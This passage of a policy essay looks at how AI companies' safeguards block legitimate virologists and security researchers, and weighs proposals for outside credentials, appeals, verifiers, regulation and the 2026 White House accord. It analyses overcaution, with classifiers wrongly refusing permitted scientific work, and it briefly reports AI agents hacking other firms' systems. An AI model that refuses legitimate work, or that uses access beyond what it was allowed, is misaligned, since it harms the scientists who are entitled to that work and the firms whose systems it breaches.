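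Open-weight models are a more complete solution, because no company can cut her off. She can run one on her laboratory's own computers, which keeps unpublished data private, and retrain it for her field. The main drawback is that these models lag the best closed ones, by six to nine months according to the estimate cited earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). It cost a tenth as much to run. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

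A delay of six to nine months matters little for many projects, but it matters a great deal to a security team whose attackers may already have the newer model, or to scientists responding to an outbreak.

Open-weight models can also come with rules, though most of the popular ones don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 106 (21.2%) came with a usage policy. Another 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for almost anything. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500, had a usage policy that neither their documentation nor their licences mentioned.

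Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce many of these policies. A policy on a separate web page may not bind someone who never saw it or agreed to it, and it may contradict the broad permission in the licence. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. Chae and colleagues consider this a safety problem and want licences written specifically for open-weight models. For a blocked scientist with a harmless project, this lack of oversight is the main appeal of open-weight models, but it helps a malicious user just as much.

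Some developers now restrict open-weight models before release by leaving dangerous material out of their training. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed material on cyberattacks, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

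The 9.5-point drop means the model fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, twice as many. A defender who has to test her own network loses the same ability as an attacker, and Moonshot can't restore it for her by checking her identity. Either of them can try to train it back in with enough data and computing power. But under this restriction, no classifier can interrupt her work by mistake, and she has no account that Moonshot could close. The model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so the removal slowed the spread of that skill but didn't stop it.

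Political pressure could make Chinese models harder for Americans to use. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives criticised American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, for relying on them, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen consider the models a security risk that would take years to remove later, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

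The chairmen's concern is reasonable, since a hidden weakness in a model that runs part of a power grid could do great damage. But security teams at power companies and laboratories on federal contracts are among the users most likely to run into American companies' restrictions. If Congress adopted the proposal before American open-weight models had caught up, these users would lose their best alternative and still depend on Anthropic or OpenAI to approve their work.

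## Proposals for moving the decision beyond a single company

When Anthropic or OpenAI blocks a user, she has few options that let anyone outside the company overrule it. Since 2025, researchers, advisers and the head of Anthropic have proposed handing part of the decision to someone else, but they disagree about which part. Some would change who verifies that a user is a virologist, while others would change who decides whether a model is safe enough to sell.

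### Credentials from outside bodies

A virologist and an impostor can send the same request, such as a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes checking the category of the answer against credentials that the user has proved in advance.

An AI company and experts in the field would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. In Wybitul's example, anyone can get information on basic biology, but protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user has the required credential. If she doesn't, it could show her which one she needs.

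If a company already refuses a request, offering verification leaves honest users no worse off, since they can still accept the refusal. Requiring verification for requests the company now answers would burden users, but it would make it harder for an attacker to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Wybitul estimates that requiring a credential for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That average has the same weakness as Anthropic's figure for fallbacks, because most of a virologist's questions might fall within the 0.85%, though she would have to prove her credentials only once.

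An identity check costs less than $2 per person. A biosafety certificate is much harder to get, and some countries may have no equivalent, so Wybitul suggests that companies approve scientists there by hand in the meantime. The system would also link people's names to their questions, which would create a risk of surveillance. Nobody has yet tested whether a classifier can sort answers into these categories accurately enough.

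Carter and Butchello (2026) worked out the checks in more detail in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts about specialised AI tools, such as models trained on protein or genome sequences. Their framework rates each tool's risk from 1 to 4. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on different variants is at level 4.

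| Risk level | Who may use the tool on a host's servers | Who may download the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |
| 4 | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it |

A user can show that she is legitimate with an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group. To show that she has a reason to use the tool, she also goes through a video call or an ID check and provides evidence such as her publications. For a specific project, she adds grant documents or names a colleague who knows her plans.

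The checks are looser for hosted tools because the host can watch how people use them. By that reasoning, the virologist shouldn't have to document a particular project to ask a chatbot about influenza, even if the chatbot were at level 4. In the application for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI asks considerably more than this of her whole institution.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person rather than automated checks to weigh the evidence. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

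Small academic developers also often can't afford the servers, lawyers and staff they would need. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap computing and to pay for new platforms. They ask those platforms to apply transparent and consistent criteria, but their recommendations don't include a way for scientists who fail the checks to appeal.

### One virologist and five companies

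Suppose a group of universities and public health institutes sets up a certifier, and five AI companies agree to recognise it. A university virologist sends the certifier her passport, her publications, her grant agreement and a letter from her biosafety officer. The certifier then issues her a two-year credential that lists her field and the most sensitive category of knowledge she may receive.

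She registers the credential with all five companies. When she asks about influenza mutations, each company's system finds the credential and lets the model answer. If she leaves the university, the certifier withdraws the credential and she loses the extra access at all five. The companies never see her grant application, which matters if one of them has a drug programme of its own.

A shared certifier also makes each mistake more serious. Suppose that five companies check applicants separately, that their errors are independent, and that each wrongly rejects 20% of genuine scientists and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. A genuine scientist who applies to all five has a 0.03% chance of being rejected by all of them (0.2⁵), and an impostor who does so has a 23% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). If one certifier makes errors at the same rates, only 5% of impostors succeed,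 but all five companies accept them, and all five reject 20% of genuine scientists.

In reality the companies ask for similar documents, so their errors are not independent, and a retired researcher may already fail all five checks. A certifier could also be more careful, since one thorough check would replace five quick ones. It would still need an appeal panel. If every scientist it wrongly rejected appealed, and the panel corrected three quarters of the mistakes, the share of genuine scientists without access would fall from 20% to 5%.

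The credential would have little effect unless it bound the companies. OpenAI now reserves the right to end a biologist's access at its sole discretion, and if it kept that right, the certifier could only advise it. The companies could instead promise to honour a valid credential unless they had evidence of misuse, and to show that evidence to the certifier. They could also pay for the checks through a flat annual fee, so that small laboratories could apply for free. But the certifier might then hesitate to criticise the companies that funded it, so research funders should probably pay part of the cost.

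### An industry body built on Glasswing

Soon after Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the political scientist Andy Hall proposed turning the project into a permanent body for the whole industry. In Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, he argued that people fear AI companies are deciding things that citizens and elected governments should decide. He thought Congress was unlikely to do much about it soon. Hall has advised technology companies for eight years, and he drew on four American precedents:

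- After the accident at Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility in the country joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against them all.
- FINRA, a private body, supervises stockbrokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.
- Underwriters Laboratories tests the safety of products. Its certificate became a practical necessity once building codes, insurers and retailers relied on it.
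- Members of the Digital Advertising Alliance publicly promise to follow its principles. If they break the promise, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue them for deceiving the public. The alliance has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

Hall concludes that self-regulation is more credible when independent experts do the assessing, staying out puts a company at a serious disadvantage, most of the industry takes part, and a regulator, insurer or court backs the self-regulatory body's judgements. Glasswing fell well short of this because Anthropic led it, OpenAI was not part of it, and it had no authority to block a launch. Hall's proposed body would have its own board and funding, standard tests that developers could prepare for, and commitments that members couldn't drop when keeping them became inconvenient. The big cloud services could put companies that stayed out at a disadvantage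 by hosting only models from those that took part.

The precedents fit AI unevenly. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from holding each other back, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. INPO also keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential, and an AI body that did the same would not help outsiders judge a usage restriction. Hall points out that American nuclear power stagnated for decades even as its safety record improved. FINRA is a more useful model for blocked users because it runs an arbitration service where customers can bring claims against their brokers.

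Hall warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel and force competitors to beg for licences. This might happen under his own suggestion about cloud services. Two of the companies enforcing the rule would profit if a rival failed to get approval, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and Google sells its own models.

Rules shared by all the companies could also harm users, because someone wrongly refused by one company would find it harder to get help from another. The body could limit this harm by setting a minimum standard for the most dangerous requests and letting each company decide the rest.

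Hall, by contrast, wants to extend the body's remit beyond cybersecurity because he thinks the public is mainly worried about the power of a few companies. He may be right about the public, but the more subjects the body covered, the more it would need board members whom the industry had not chosen.

His plan gives blocked users no way to appeal, though his point about the Federal Trade Commission could help them. If member companies publicly promised to review every ban within ten days and then ignored appeals, the commission could treat the broken promise as deception. It could not act on ignored appeals if the companies had promised only to prevent misuse.

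### An independent appeal board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to let outsiders overrule its decisions about users. Meta pays for the board through a trust, and the board can order Facebook or Instagram to restore a post. According to Free Systems, the board has real legal authority, but Hall, who played a small part in designing it, regrets that other companies have not joined.

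In May 2021 the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but wrong to make the suspension indefinite, a penalty that Facebook's published rules did not include. Facebook then changed the suspension to two years. A similar board could require an AI company to tell banned users which rule it applied, which many can't find out today.

But the board can hear very few of the appeals it receives. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14 of them. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. An AI appeal board would therefore have to choose cases whose outcomes could settle many others. For example, it might decide whether a scientist who hid her location can get her account back once her institution vouches for her work.

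Meta has to obey the board's rulings on particular posts but can reject its advice on general rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them. An AI board with the same limit would have a serious weakness, since most blocked biologists object to a general rule rather than to a mistake in applying it.

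The board's mistakes would also be harder to correct in AI cases, because Meta can take down a restored post again, but nobody can take back instructions for growing a virus. A sensible board might therefore order a company to reopen an account or accept a scientist's credentials, but let the company decide on the most dangerous individual answers. Board members would need security checks because they would have to read some dangerous conversations. To help anyone during an outbreak, the board would have to work faster than Meta's, which often takes months.

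### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal is for a government to license private firms to inspect AI companies. These verifiers could see evidence that a company won't publish, such as the share of dangerous requests that Anthropic's biology classifier misses. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of former White House adviser Dean Ball, compared the idea to accounting, where private bodies write the standards, private firms apply them and public authorities oversee both. The reader thought this would work for AI only if every verifier used the same standard, because otherwise nobody could compare the results.

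Users have a large stake in what the standard measures. If a verifier counts only the dangerous requests that get through, a company can pass by blocking almost all biology requests. If the verifier also counts harmless requests that the classifier blocks, the company has to reduce both.

The company being inspected usually pays for such inspections, and this is the main reason they could fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments sold by the banks that paid the agencies. An AI company that could choose its own verifier would have a similar reason to look for a lenient one. The government could prevent this by assigning the verifiers and collecting the fees itself.

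Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't easily game.

Experience with a related arrangement partly supports him. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz wrote that the companies had not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. That is a fair reason, but evaluators with limited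 access may miss important evidence.

Licensing could encourage the release of dangerous models. Another of Hyperdimensional's readers considered a scheme that exempted any ability already available in open-weight models. A company could avoid the licensing delay by publishing its new model's weights, which would make the model's abilities exempt. The public would then have less protection than if the company had sold access to the model without a licence.

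### A regulator modelled on aviation

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the export controls of June 2026, proposed a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results were unacceptable.

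Either a public agency or private firms authorised by the government could do the testing. Amodei wanted to confine the blocking power to the four risks and to protect companies from arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, but the essay does not describe an appeal procedure or specify who would pay for the tests. In November he went further and wanted regulators to be able to stop a model's training as well as its release, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

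Unlike a voluntary scheme, a regulator could stop a company that did not want to be careful. It could also improve on the government's conduct in June, when officials cut off Fable 5 without published criteria and under doubtful legal authority. A statute that specified the risks and the tests would let a court check whether officials had followed it.

But it would do little for the virologist. Amodei's regulator would approve or block Fable 5 as a whole and leave Anthropic to decide which biologists' questions go to a weaker model, just as the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe and leaves the airline to decide whom to sell a ticket to. It might even make the virologist's problem worse, because a company that needed approval for its safeguards would have a reason to make them very broad, and might have to wait for permission to loosen them the way Anthropic did in August. Amodei does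 propose that people facing adverse government action have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's, but this right would not apply against a company.

Aviation also offers a warning about letting companies assess their own products. The FAA let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

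Critics on the right consider the plan too burdensome. David Sacks, one of President Trump's advisers, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans get their driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied to another critic that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down. That doesn't fully answer the objection, but he takes it more seriously in his essay, where he concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He adds that when Anthropic wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for itself, some that mattered very little could take up nearly all of the effort. Such requirements would be harder to fix in law, because Congress may take years to amend a law, while a company can rewrite its own list in a week.

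Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised a different worry after Amodei returned to the subject in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported Le Pogam's view that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials. Le Pogam also thought that established companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

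The events of June lend some support to the first of these objections, although Amodei had asked for protection against political abuse. The second applies directly to Anthropic, which published a draft law alongside the June essay and promised substantial money to promote it. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers, but a start-up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

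Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would take decisions about the most powerful future models away from companies entirely, but it would not settle who may ask today's models about influenza.

### The White House accord

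On 29 September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms' systems, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to four measures, listed by NDTV Profit (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
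- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the banks did with the rating agencies. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

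Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation, and reported that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord has far fewer signatories than Glasswing had members, but they include OpenAI, the rival developer whose absence Hall saw as a weakness of Glasswing. It could have some legal force through the mechanism Hall described, because a company that publicly signs a commitment and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. That legal force depends on whether an administration that praised "tremendous self-policing" would want to bring such a case.

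None of the four measures concerns users whom a company wrongly blocks. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the controls should give customers and the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". A classifier that sends every virologist to a weaker model may be operating as its developer intended, in which case an auditor who checked it could have nothing to report to the board committee.

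### What Americans think

Neither companies nor the government has much public trust on AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

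These answers predate every 2025 and 2026 restriction described here, and opinions may have changed. They suggest support for legal limits, and perhaps for giving some of the work to bodies that neither companies nor politicians control. They don't show where the limits should be. Someone who wants stricter rules for AI companies may also want her doctor to get a straight answer from an AI model about a virus, and Pew didn't ask respondents to weigh the two against each other.

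### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new models until it got better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today described it more narrowly, as a delay to some frontier models. Most of the attention went to a separate six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model.

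Anthropic has a good case for waiting. If its filters can't yet handle a more capable model, a release could do harm that the company can't undo. Amodei acknowledged that holding models back had been costly, and rivals may use the time to catch up. But the decision is as unilateral as the one to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that outsiders can't check the training delay and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The same criticism applies to the release pause. The article also noted that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had gone on sale on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic listed its shares, so customers already had the newest products.

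The table shows what each proposal would have required of Anthropic if it had been in force.

| Proposal | To begin the pause | During the pause or to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside credentials | Nothing | Consider certified scientists for any early access it gives to selected users |
| Industry body | Test results against a standard that members had agreed in advance | Pass the same tests as its rivals |
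| Appeal board | Nothing, if the board hears only individual cases | Give reasons to a user whom it refuses early access, and obey a ruling in her favour |
| Licensed verifiers | Nothing | Let a verifier confirm that the filters meet a public standard |
| Aviation-style regulator | Nothing, since a company may always hold back its own model | Pass outside tests for the four risks |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring of the models | Let an outside auditor assess the controls and report to a board committee |

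Most of the proposals would therefore have affected how the pause ends more than whether it began. That is reasonable, because releasing a dangerous model does more lasting harm than delaying a safe one by a few weeks. It is harder to justify leaving a long pause to the company, especially if some customers get the new models in the meantime. A pause in general release allows this, and in April Anthropic took the same approach when it gave Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen.

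Anthropic could also meet its goal of better misuse detection either by building filters that distinguish virologists from attackers more accurately or by tightening its existing filters, which would catch more virologists along with more attackers. An auditor who measured only misuse would approve either approach.
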